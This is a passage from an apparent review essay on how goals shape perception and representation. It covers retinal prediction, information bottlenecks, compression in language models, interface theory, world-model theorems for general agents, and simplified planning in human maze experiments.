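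This is weaker evidence for an optimal retina than it may seem. The error is large enough that the five-cell group's true value could be 60 per cent of the limit. Each cell also belongs to 270,725 possible groups of five, so even a partial search would find some groups that seemed close to the limit by luck. Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that not every group comes close to the limit. They argue that a random group doesn't have to, because what matters is which cells the brain reads together. Measuring the best groups again on new data would show how much of their apparent efficiency was luck.

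They also asked whether the brain could repeat the process, with the retina's own next activity as Y. This time the retina saw a film of fish swimming in a tank. For groups of four cells, they tried all 65,536 rules by which one more neuron could turn the group's activity into a spike or silence. The best rules kept about 82 per cent of the available information on average. When they did the same with the moving bar, some of these imaginary neurons responded to motion at a constant speed, although nobody had designed them to detect motion. *Maximally efficient prediction in the early fly visual system may support evasive flight maneuvers* reports that a network of neurons in the fly similarly comes close to the limit for predicting its own input 10 milliseconds ahead.

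Palmer and colleagues give a general argument for such codes. Information can be valuable to an organism only if it helps predict what the organism will experience, and only a tiny fraction of the information reaching the senses does so. A sensory system can therefore discard the rest, whatever the organism's goals are.

The argument is convincing for information that would be useless to any animal. But a code of 0.11 bits also has to discard most of what is predictable, and the most predictable feature of a scene may not be the most useful one. A salamander might do better to keep a rough signal of an approaching predator than a precise record of drifting weeds. The experiment had only one moving object and did not vary the animal's goal, so it can't show whether the retina ignores goals. If the retina does keep whatever is most predictive, we could learn about the salamander's surroundings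 from the retina's code, but not about what the salamander wants.

### Freezing the encoder

Schaffner and colleagues put the reward into the loss. They trained their networks to minimise

expected reward loss + β × I,

where I is roughly the information that the encoder passes on. Here β multiplies the information, so raising it increases the compression, the opposite of its effect in the original method.

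The exact mutual information is hard to compute in a neural network because it depends on the average distribution of codes over all inputs. The *variational* form of the bottleneck replaces this average with a simple fixed distribution and penalises the encoder by how far, on average, the distribution of codes for each input diverges from it. This penalty is never smaller than the true mutual information, so keeping it low keeps the information low. If the task is to predict Y, a second part of the network does so from the code, and its logarithmic loss replaces the term I(T;Y). The network can then learn by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

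The networks did the same task with striped patches as the people. An encoder turned each image into four noisy numbers, a layer of 20 units combined the numbers from both images, and a final unit chose left or right. Schaffner and colleagues trained some networks for the fixed prize and others for the rising reward, and matched their accuracy. The fixed-prize networks encoded angles near vertical and horizontal more precisely than the rising-reward networks did, and diagonal angles less precisely, as the theory predicts.

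Schaffner and colleagues then took networks trained for the fixed prize, froze the weights up to and including the encoder, and retrained the later layers for the rising reward. These networks still lost more reward than networks trained for the rising reward from the start. Making the later layers larger did not help. When they let the encoder change as well, it switched to the reward code and the difference disappeared.

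The later layers could not compensate because of the *data-processing inequality*. As *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, states it for the bottleneck, if T depends on Y only through X, then

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

T can't carry more information about Y than X does. Someone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y from T, so X and T together carry exactly as much information about Y as X does, and T alone can't carry more than the two together. The same reasoning applies at each later stage, so no calculation on a code can restore information that the encoder has lost. If the encoder for the four blocks keeps only colour, a later network of any size can only guess the shape.

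The frozen networks had lost less than this. Their encoders still represented diagonal angles, but not precisely enough for the new reward. The later layers can only choose left or right based on the codes, so the best rule for making that choice sets a ceiling on the reward. Because of the inequality, larger later layers can't raise that ceiling. It was lower than it could have been because the encoder had learned to avoid mistakes of every size equally, and large mistakes now mattered more.

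Encoding for reward rather than accuracy may bring only a small advantage in this task. With the angle frequencies from the experiments, the previous section's formulas imply that the best accuracy code loses about 6 per cent more reward than the best reward code with the same number of steps. An accuracy code with about 3 per cent more steps would do as well as the reward code. These figures are only rough, because the formulas assume many narrow steps and independently chosen angles.

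They also show when freezing the encoder would do no harm. An encoder with plenty of capacity and little noise would distinguish all the angles that matter under either scheme, and the later layers could learn the new task from its codes. The inequality would still hold, but it wouldn't prevent the network from doing well. Capacity here depends on the noise as well as on how many numbers the encoder uses. Schaffner and colleagues obtained similar results with encoders of between 2 and 16 numbers, probably because the noise and the penalty limited the information in every case.

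A stage of the network can carry a trace of the goal without an information penalty of its own, as long as the network learns as a whole. When Schaffner and colleagues moved the penalty from the encoder to the decision layer, the encoder's precision still followed the reward, because training had adjusted the encoder to make up for what the network would lose later.

### Do large networks have a bottleneck?

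In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks in general learn by compressing their input, even without an added penalty for information. They predicted that a network would first gain information about the right answers and then discard irrelevant information about the input. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported these two phases in small networks in 2017. Other researchers soon disputed how general the result was. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that the compression could result from the particular function each unit applied to its input. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks did not always need to compress to do well on new data.

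Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models, which learn by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. They found both phases in the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2, where slow compression took up most of the training. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then moved slowly away from the limit. They also compared 47 finished models from six families. Models with more information about the output per bit of information about the input tended to score higher on standard tests, with a correlation of 0.52.

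These measurements are approximate. Conklin and colleagues group a model's internal states by direction, using random reference directions with soft boundaries. They represent the text before and after each point by at most four tokens, and usually one. Their limit of one bit about the output for each bit about the input is also a simplification, and can be looser than the true limit.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, seem to show the opposite. They prove that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost certainly lead to different internal states at the last token, both before and after training. Each state therefore identifies its prompt, so I(X;T), computed exactly, never falls. They compared about 5 billion pairs of states from 100,000 prompts and found no two the same. They also recovered 100 prompts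 of 20 tokens each from the small model GPT-2 without error, using the internal states at every position.

The two results are compatible because they use different degrees of precision. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was 0.001 apart. Nikolaou and colleagues count these states as different, while the method of Conklin and colleagues would hardly distinguish them. Noise in a brain, or in the encoders that Schaffner and colleagues trained, could erase a difference this small, but a computer can usually preserve it. Large language models compress their input in the sense that some distinctions become faint, but a later stage could in principle recover them.

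In practice, recovering them can be very hard. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze encoders and trained new decoders to reconstruct a 512-token text from the encoder's last internal state. When the encoder had learned to predict the next token, the decoder got about 5 per cent of the tokens right, hardly more than with an untrained encoder. When an encoder of the same type had instead learned to reproduce its input, the decoder got 34 per cent right with one architecture and 77 per cent with another. The encoders learned from the same collection of texts, so the training objective must have determined how much the decoder could recover. That is a goal trace if we treat the objective as the goal. The experiment measured what a decoder can extract with a reasonable amount of computing, so the rest of the text may still be there in principle.

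A model's immediate task has less effect on what its internal states contain. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave a picture of several objects to three models that process images and text, and asked each for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. They then trained linear classifiers to identify other facts about the picture from the model's internal states. The classifiers were almost perfect at identifying colours, shapes and other features not mentioned in the question, including those of background objects. They were less accurate only on the location of the object named in the question.

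This is nearly the reverse of the frozen-encoder result. The models' internal states stayed fixed, but a new final stage could use them for questions that nobody had asked. The output kept less of this information. The models' scores for "yes" and "no" mostly carried information that could change the answer, such as how much noise Fedzechkina and colleagues had added to the picture. The scores for other possible words also revealed unmentioned features of the object, such as its size and material, and to some extent the background.

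Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that it isn't clear what Y would be for a general-purpose model. Its next task might be to write a caption or answer a follow-up question, and it can't predict which. If it kept only the colour of a block because the first question was about colour, it couldn't answer a second question about shape.

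## One goal or many: when accurate perception pays

Like a general-purpose model, an animal has many tasks, and it uses the same eyes to feed, find mates and escape. Cognitive scientists disagree about what kind of perception evolves under these conditions. Donald Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash argue that perception tracks payoffs and need not resemble the world at all. Some of their critics reply that an animal with enough different goals does best by seeing the world roughly as it is.

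### Perception as an interface

Most vision scientists think perception is largely *veridical*, meaning it depicts the world accurately, if not completely. David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* shaped the field, held that human vision gives a true description of what is there. Hoffman and Singh (2012), in *Computational Evolutionary Perception*, object that natural selection depends only on fitness, which is the payoff in their models. Fitness depends on the animal, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the world. The same meadow is worth more to a hungry rabbit than to a full one. Hoffman and Singh conclude that selection favours perception tuned to fitness over perception tuned to truth.

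Hoffman and his colleagues' *interface theory* compares perception to a computer desktop. Dragging an icon to the bin deletes a file, but the icon's colour and position don't show what the file looks like inside the machine. A desktop that did show this would be harder to use. They apply the comparison even to space, time and shape, which they regard as parts of the human interface that may have no counterpart in the world.

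The theory's argument depends heavily on payoffs that rise and then fall. Too little water or salt kills an animal, and so does too much. A percept that tracked such a payoff would lose the order of the underlying quantity. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) count the possible payoff functions and find that almost none preserve order or several other kinds of structure. Even with only five levels of water and three possible payoffs, just 39 of the 243 ways to assign the payoffs never reverse direction.

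This count treats every assignment as equally likely, including those in which neighbouring levels have unrelated payoffs. Prakash, Fields and colleagues defend this as the only unbiased choice. But payoffs in nature often change gradually, so the count probably exaggerates how much a percept tuned to payoffs would distort the world's structure. A payoff that changes gradually but peaks in the middle would still cause some distortion.

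### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a 2017 draft by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, sets up a contest between two ways of choosing. An animal receives a signal *x* from each of several territories and picks one territory. It knows the payoff *f*(*w*) of every state of the world *w*, how common each state is, and how likely each state is to produce each signal. From these probabilities it can calculate the posterior *P*(*w*|*x*) by Bayes's rule.

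An animal with the "Truth" strategy finds the single most probable state for each signal and looks up that state's payoff. It then picks the territory where this payoff is highest. An animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy instead calculates the expected payoff of each signal,

*F*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*w*) *P*(*w*|*x*),

and picks the highest.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods, whose payoffs are 20, 4 and 3. The food worth 20 has a prior probability of 1/7, and the other two have 3/7 each. The food worth 4 produces signal A three-quarters of the time and signal B otherwise. The other two foods produce B three-quarters of the time and A otherwise.

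| Signal | Posterior for the foods worth 20, 4 and 3 | Payoff of the most probable food | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/13, 9/13, 3/13 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 | 3 | 6.6 |

When offered both signals, the Truth animal picks A because 4 is more than 3, and its payoff averages 5. The Fitness-only animal picks B and averages 6.6.

Truth can never beat Fitness-only in this contest, because Fitness-only by definition picks the highest expected payoff. The theorem also concerns how often Truth does strictly worse. Prakash and colleagues conclude that across all possible payoffs and priors, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least

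(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of possible signals. With ten signals this is 78 per cent, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows.

The argument for this number is much weaker. It relies on a count of the ways the two strategies could favour the same signal, and the count is wrong, since with two signals it gives a probability of 2. If the strategies' preferences were unrelated, they would favour the same signal with probability 1/*n*, and the bound would still hold. But their preferences are unrelated only if the payoff of the most probable state does not help predict the payoffs of the other states that produce the same signal. Where similar states produce the same signal and have similar payoffs, the two strategies will often agree.

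### A Bayesian who keeps the whole posterior

The Truth strategy discards most of what the animal has worked out. After signal B, the animal calculates a one in five chance of the food worth 20, then acts as if that chance were zero. Picking the most probable state is the best policy for an agent that gains only by naming the state correctly and loses equally from every mistake. So the contest is between an agent that optimises the score and one that optimises how often it names the state correctly.

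A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected payoff keeps the probabilities of all three foods, multiplies them by the payoffs and picks B. The Fitness-only animal does exactly this, and Prakash and colleagues calculate its expected payoffs from the same posterior over states of the world. The theorem therefore counts against agents that reduce their beliefs to one best guess, but not against agents with accurate beliefs.

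The autopilot could act on a single best estimate because its loss function was quadratic. With payoffs of 20, 4 and 3, the estimator has to pass the full distribution to the controller. It can still calculate that distribution without knowing the payoffs, so the weaker kind of separation between estimation and control still holds. The theorem also can't be used to determine which senses evolve, because both animals have the same ones.

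The published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), claims only that if perception consists of inferring states of the objective world, a strategy that doesn't try to estimate the true state does better. Prakash and colleagues take this as a reason to reject the idea that perception works this way, and propose that the inference happens in a space of perceptual representations that need not resemble the world. But the better strategy also uses probabilities of states of the world, so its success is no evidence against representing them.

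Prakash and colleagues argue that the theorem also covers payoffs that change, since both animals face the same payoffs at any moment. Suppose the best food goes bad and its payoff falls from 20 to 3. The expected payoffs become 3.7 for A and 3.2 for B, so the animal should switch to A. An animal that knows the probabilities of the three foods can work this out at once. An animal that stored only the old expected payoffs, 5 and 6.6, would keep choosing B. To keep winning as payoffs change, the Fitness-only animal needs to know about the foods themselves.

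### Five levels of water

No later calculation can restore information that the senses lose, so it matters what they encode. Suppose the water in an animal's pool has five equally likely levels, from drought to flood, with payoffs of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. A percept that encodes only the payoff doesn't distinguish drought from flood, or slightly too little water from slightly too much.

If the animal can only stay or leave, this does no harm. For example, if leaving is worth 0.5, the animal should leave when the payoff is 0 and stay otherwise, and knowing the exact level would not help it decide.

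Now suppose the animal can't leave but can add or drain as much water as it likes. If it knows the level, it can always reach the best one. If it perceives only a payoff of 0, it has to guess whether to add water or drain it, and half the time it will guess wrong.

| Percept | Bits | Average payoff if it can stay or leave | Average payoff if it can add or drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact level | 2.32 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
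| Payoff only | 1.52 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Too little, right or too much | 1.52 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The last percept takes as many bits as the payoff percept but keeps the levels in order. It is worse for deciding whether to leave but better for managing the water. The payoff percept would do even worse at managing the water if adding water to a flood or draining a pool in a drought meant death rather than a payoff of 0.

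The final levels have the same payoffs in both tasks, and only the available actions differ. Across the five starting levels, adding two levels of water is worth 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and draining two is worth 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A percept that encoded both payoffs would distinguish all five levels and put them in order. So even a percept tuned purely to payoffs can become accurate about the water once the animal has enough actions available.

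### Frogs with several goals

Marr had already suggested flexibility as the reason human vision became accurate. He thought a housefly, which needs vision mainly to control its flight, probably has no real conception of a surface and relies on a few triggers. One of them makes it land when the scene expands fast enough.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) use this idea to reply to interface theory in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If its perception of salt were tuned to egg-laying, very fresh and very salty pools would look the same. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, so a hungry frog with this perception could not tell where to go.

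A defender of interface theory could answer that the frog's perception changes with its goal, so that pools look one way when it is hungry and another when it is ready to lay eggs. Berke and colleagues reply that human perception does not seem to work this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that this view of perception is controversial, and make their argument conditional on it. The experiments with rewarded stripes suggest that payoffs can change human vision over hundreds of rounds. This barely weakens the argument, which requires only that perception changes more slowly than goals do.

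To test the idea, Berke and colleagues adapted the evolutionary simulations that Hoffman's group had used to support interface theory. The world contains 11 amounts of a resource, and each simulated animal sees each amount as either red or green. They count a perceptual system as veridical if a single boundary separates the red amounts from the green ones. About 1 per cent of possible systems meet this condition, so nearly all of the randomly generated animals at the start do not.

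Each generation has 1,000 animals and 100 rounds. In each round, an animal sees between 2 and 11 of the amounts, works out whether red or green has the higher expected payoff for its current goal, and takes something of that colour. It always knows its current goal, but its colours stay the same for life. Animals that earn more have more offspring, which inherit their colours with occasional mutations. Every goal is a smooth payoff function that peaks inside the range, because if payoffs only rose or only fell, a system tuned to them would be veridical anyway.

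For each number of goals, Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each lasting 1,500 generations. With one goal, the most common perceptual system at the end was veridical in 8 per cent of the simulations, which roughly reproduces the earlier results. With five goals it was veridical in 12 per cent, with 200 in more than half, and with 2,000 in 97 per cent.

Animals may not need that many goals for accurate perception to be worthwhile, if the goals are different enough. In another set of simulations with only two goals, veridical systems won about 10 per cent of the time when the payoff functions were almost identical, 91 per cent when they overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. Martínez's 2019 paper *Usefulness drives representations to truth* also offers counterexamples to interface theory. Berke and colleagues cite it as one of two earlier papers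 to consider several payoff functions.

Hoffman and Singh wrote in 2012 that they saw no principled reason why more fitness functions should lead to veridical perception, though they left the question open. The simulations provide a reason. A percept that merges distant amounts helps only with goals for which those amounts have similar payoffs, while one that merges neighbouring amounts works reasonably well for any goal whose payoff changes gradually. Berke and colleagues point out that keeping the amounts in order would have no advantage if payoffs jumped about from one amount to the next.

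Berke and colleagues conclude that people see the world as it is, which goes well beyond this result. Their veridical animals keep the amounts in order but learn at most one bit about them. For example, an animal that sees amounts 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green can't tell 1 from 5. Defenders of interface theory can say that such a percept is still an interface, since selection shaped it only through payoffs, and Berke and colleagues agree. The simulations count against the claim that an interface must distort the order of the world, but they can't show that space or time exists outside perception, because an ordered world is built into them.

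### Many goals and few bits

When information is limited, having many goals does not make perception neutral between them. Suppose the earlier autopilot, which has two bits to divide between altitude and sideways position, flies surveys on four days out of five and follows a narrow corridor on the fifth. Only altitude matters on the surveys, and only sideways position matters in the corridor. If errors are equally bad on both kinds of flight and the autopilot can't change its sensor between them, its average loss gives altitude errors a weight of 0.8 and sideways errors a weight of 0.2. The best sensor then uses 1.5 bits for altitude and 0.5 for sideways position, as it would for a single goal with weights of 4 and 1.

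If the corridor flights came up less than once in 17 days, the sensor should ignore sideways position. Each goal's weight is its frequency multiplied by the loss from an error when the goal arises, so a rare goal can still receive bits if errors are bad enough. An observer who examined the sensor could at best recover these weights, and could not tell a common, minor goal from a rare, vital one with the same weight.

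This also helps to explain why, in the frog-like simulations with 2,000 goals, 82 per cent of the animals evolved to divide the resource almost evenly, into one group of five amounts and another of six. Berke and colleagues had drawn the peaks of the payoff functions evenly from the whole range. If most goals had depended on telling small amounts apart, the boundary would presumably have moved towards the small amounts. The percept would still have been veridical in their sense, but it would also have partly reflected the goals.

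Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, ask how much information an animal needs as its world becomes more complicated. Their world has *N* equally likely states, and each way of mistaking one state for another has its own fixed penalty. Mistaking a tiger for a bush, for example, is far worse than mistaking it for a lion. The animal's total loss is the average penalty *D* plus a term proportional to the mutual information between the world and its percepts. Marzen and DeDeo draw the penalties at random and calculate the fewest bits that keep the average penalty at or below a given *D*.

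The answer depends on the *minimal confound*, the smallest penalty for any mistake. If the animal tolerates an average penalty above this, the number of bits it needs levels off as *N* grows. Suppose the animal can tolerate confusing each state with a tenth of all states. It can then represent a state by any of these substitutes, which takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whether the world has a hundred states or a million.

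An animal that keeps its average penalty below the minimal confound has no such shortcut, because every mistake carries a penalty above that limit. To keep the average to half the minimal confound, it must identify the state exactly at least half of the time. The number of bits it needs then grows in proportion to log *N*. Marzen and DeDeo suggest that in worlds of rapidly increasing complexity, well-adapted animals will end up close to the boundary, just able to make the subtlest distinctions.

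These results depend on random penalties, with no tendency for similar states to be similarly dangerous, and Marzen and DeDeo describe them as a first step. But they show why an animal with limited resources could survive in a world far too complicated for it to represent. The animal would perceive states as the same if confusing them did little harm, so its percepts would reflect its penalties as well as its surroundings. Adding goals changes the penalties, and if more confusions become harmful, the animal will need more bits or make more mistakes.

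### What a generally competent agent must know

Berke and colleagues show that many goals favour accurate perception in one kind of simulation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about agents that can achieve many goals in *General agents contain world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous. Researchers apply it to anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the *transition probabilities*, which are the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

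They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. It receives a goal as an instruction and responds to each situation with a definite action. A goal may be to reach a state at the next time step or eventually, to complete a sequence of such subgoals, or to complete any one of several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

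The agent doesn't have to be optimal. For every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how likely it is that opening a sluice raises the water. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a left-hand button, then open the sluice 100 times and have the water rise at most *k* times, or press a right-hand button, then open the sluice 100 times and have the water rise more than *k* times. Its first action shows which outcome it is aiming for. If the true probability is 0.7, a competent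 agent should press the right-hand button when *k* is small and switch to the left at around 70. We estimate the probability by dividing the switching point by 100.

For *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the true probability is one half. If the true probability is 0.01, the limit on the error is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could be unaware that the event ever happens. The limit shrinks to zero as *n* grows, even for an agent with a high failure rate. An agent that is competent at long enough tasks must therefore have an accurate model, even if its designers didn't give it one.

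Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly with the square root of the depth of the goals the agent could handle. This suggests the method may also work on agents that neglect rare goals to save information, though the environment was very small.

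### Agents with fewer goals

The theorem guarantees much less about narrower agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its behaviour can't be used to bound any transition probability. Its choice between two actions shows at most which is more likely to work, and each action's probability of success, taken alone, could still be anything from 0 to 1.

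An agent with a single distant goal is also narrow. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so the agent may or may not have an accurate model. An animal that only ever stays or leaves doesn't need to know what adding water would do. Some game-playing programs likewise do well with models trained only to predict reward and value.

Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which many people cite as proof that any controller of a system must contain a model of it. They point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to each state with a definite action. A controller that takes the same action in every state would meet that condition, but it would be odd to call it a model.

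For an agent with a wide range of goals, the recovered model describes the environment. Two agents with different but equally wide ranges of goals should have nearly the same model, and an observer could not use the accurate parts to tell them apart. The observer could still learn something about an agent's goals from the model's errors, such as errors about rare events that the agent has never needed to predict.

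Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The betting method requires this limit because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, whereas the original goals combine a huge number. With the simpler goals, the error of the estimate can shrink faster, in proportion to log *n*/*n*.

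The original theorem can't settle the argument about interface theory because it assumes that the agent sees the state completely, and the argument is about whether animals do. Cifuentes also reports an extension to environments that the agent sees only in part. Richens and colleagues had left open what an agent would have to learn about the hidden parts of such an environment to be equally flexible.

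In the water example, an animal that perceives only payoffs can't tell a drought from a flood, because both look worthless. Adding two levels of water to a pool that looks worthless makes it perfect half of the time and leaves it worthless the other half. The animal could model these odds exactly and still achieve much less than one that could tell drought from flood.

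## Planning with simplified models: people in mazes and machines in games

An agent with a wide range of goals needs an accurate model of its surroundings, but it usually pursues only one goal at a time. Someone crossing a room to open a window has to plan around the sofa but can ignore the bookshelf. If people build a partial model for each plan, their goals could shape what they represent even when they can see the whole room. Some game-playing programs go further and learn only one model, for one goal.

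### A map for one journey

Theories of planning have mostly assumed that a planner has a complete, fixed representation of the problem and saves effort by considering fewer sequences of actions. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people also simplify the representation itself. A simplified representation, which they call a *construal*, includes some of the task's causes and effects, such as being blocked by a particular obstacle, and leaves out the rest.

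The value of a construal *c* is

VOR(*c*) = *U*(π_*c*) − *C*(*c*).

Here π_*c* is the plan that would be best if the construal were true, *U* is how well that plan works in the real task, and *C*(*c*) is the number of effects in the construal. In Ho and colleagues' mazes, each step lowers *U* by 1 and each obstacle in the construal adds 1 to *C*, so representing an obstacle is worthwhile if it saves more than one step.

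Suppose a walker can take a short route of 10 steps or a longer one of 14, which includes a detour around a hedge. A fence closes the far end of the short route, and a pond lies away from both routes. If the walker runs into something the plan left out, they lose 100.

| What the walker represents | Payoff of the plan | Obstacles | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Fence | −100 | 1 | −101 |
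| Fence and hedge | −14 | 2 | −16 |
| Fence, hedge and pond | −14 | 3 | −17 |

The best construal includes the fence, although the walker never goes near it, because otherwise they would plan to take the short route. It leaves out the pond. If the walker were going somewhere beyond the pond, the pond would matter and the hedge might not, so the construal has a goal trace.

A rationally inattentive walker would remain uncertain about the neglected pond, while this walker plans as if it did not exist. The assumption is false but harmless, since no good plan goes that way. The penalty also depends on the number of obstacles in the walker's model, rather than on bits of information. Because the walker can see everything, the goal affects which of the things they see go into the model they plan with, and need not affect their eyesight.

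To predict which obstacles people would represent, Ho and colleagues had a computer try every possible construal (128 for a maze with seven obstacles), make the best plan for each, and score that plan in the real maze. Ho and colleagues claim only that people's construals resemble the result, not that people carry out this calculation.

### What people remember of a maze

On each round, participants moved a blue dot to a goal on an 11-by-11 grid. A cross of walls always stood in the middle, and seven other obstacles appeared in different places each time. In the first experiment, 161 people completed 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. As the model predicted, awareness was higher for obstacles it was more likely to include, rising by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each standard deviation in the probability of inclusion. In the second experiment, with 162 people,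 the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so people had to plan the whole route in advance. Awareness rose by 0.12 for the same increase in probability.

These ratings rely on people's own accounts of what they noticed, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory. They designed four mazes with obstacles that, like the fence, affected the best plan but stood far from the best path. After each maze, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was the real one. Their odds of being right nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction.

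People might also remember an obstacle because it is easy to see or because they moved past it. To check this, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns for the same lengths of time to 88 people who were doing an unrelated task. Another 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning them. When the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered, the model's coefficient fell only from 0.65 to 0.58 for correct recall, but from 0.10 to 0.04 for confidence and from 0.18 to 0.05 for awareness. Looking and moving may therefore explain much of people's sense of having noticed an obstacle, but they explain little of their ability to say where it was.

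The group with the unrelated task is also the closest thing to a test for a goal trace, because it saw the same pictures with a different purpose. Ho and colleagues changed the start, the goal and the obstacles together instead of sending people to different destinations in the same maze, so the claim that a new destination would change what people remember depends on the model.

In another version, people saw only the start, the goal and the central walls, and had to move the mouse over an obstacle to reveal it. They were more likely to reveal obstacles that the model included, and looked at them for longer. Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors, including two search algorithms and each obstacle's distance from the path. For each of nine measures, removing their model from the analysis worsened the fit the most or second most of all the predictors.

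Ho and colleagues call their theory *value-guided construal*. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends it from mazes to driving, where a construal includes only some of the cars on the road.

### Simplifying along the way

To know that the pond doesn't matter, a walker would seem to need to first make a plan that takes it into account. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that finding the exact best construal takes more work than planning with every obstacle. They propose that people build the construal while they plan.

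In their model, the planner starts with a nearly empty map and sketches a route to the goal. It imagines following the route, checking each step against the scene. If an obstacle is in the way, the planner adds it to the map and finds a new route from there. It gradually forgets obstacles it has not needed for a while.

Our walker would first imagine taking the short route, run into the fence and add it to the construal, then switch to the longer route, run into the hedge and add that too. The walker would never consider the pond. This gives the best construal without comparing any construals. The theories differ when two routes look equally short and only one is blocked. Value-guided construal always includes the obstacle on the blocked route, whereas a just-in-time planner includes it only if it happens to try that route first.

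Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data. The just-in-time model's predictions of recall correlated with people's answers at 0.95, compared with 0.93 for value-guided construal. This result hardly distinguishes the theories, because their predictions also correlated with each other at 0.95. The just-in-time model had a larger advantage in predicting which obstacles people chose to reveal with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in another.

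A new experiment distinguished the theories more clearly. People saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted which of five bins it would fall into, then answered questions about where the obstacles had been. Some obstacles were in the ball's path but made no difference to the bin. Others made a large difference, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better, whereas value-guided construal predicts that they will ignore the first kind and remember the second. With settings fitted to an earlier experiment, the correlation with recall was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for value-guided construal.

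If Chen and colleagues are right, people's memories reflect what they imagined, and reflect their goals only indirectly. In a maze, memories still depend on the goal, because the destination determines which routes people imagine. In the ball task, gravity determines the ball's path, so someone paid for naming the right bin and someone paid for predicting how long the ball takes to fall would presumably imagine the same fall and remember the same obstacles. Chen and colleagues did not vary what they paid for, so nobody has tested this.

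A just-in-time planner can also be efficient. In 40 randomly generated mazes, it represented fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the length of its route, the computation it needed and the number of obstacles it represented, and varied the weights on the last two. The just-in-time model scored best for most weights. Value-guided construal scored best only when computation had zero weight and the number of obstacles had little weight.

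These advantages depend on the scene staying in view and on obstacles mattering only when something comes close to them. Someone planning a trip across their home town can't check each imagined step by looking and may start from a remembered set of landmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that people in familiar places combine the two methods.

### What the current goal does not explain

Some of what people represent has little to do with the plan they are making. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues reanalysed two of the original maze experiments and ran a new one with eye tracking. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, and less aware of the obstacles furthest away, even after the analysis controlled for each obstacle's relevance to the plan. People's awareness also matched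 value-guided construal better when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right.

Attention seems to work here like a spotlight that is too wide to pick out single obstacles, so people may remember an obstacle because it was near one that mattered to their plan. Adding such a spotlight to value-guided construal improved its predictions. The effect varied considerably between people, and da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that those with the strongest effect also divided obstacles most sharply into noticed and unnoticed.

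People also hold on to simplifications that suited earlier problems. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. Many failed to see that they could empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Psychologists call this *functional fixedness*. In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) attribute it to the mental effort of representing details and of switching from one representation to another.

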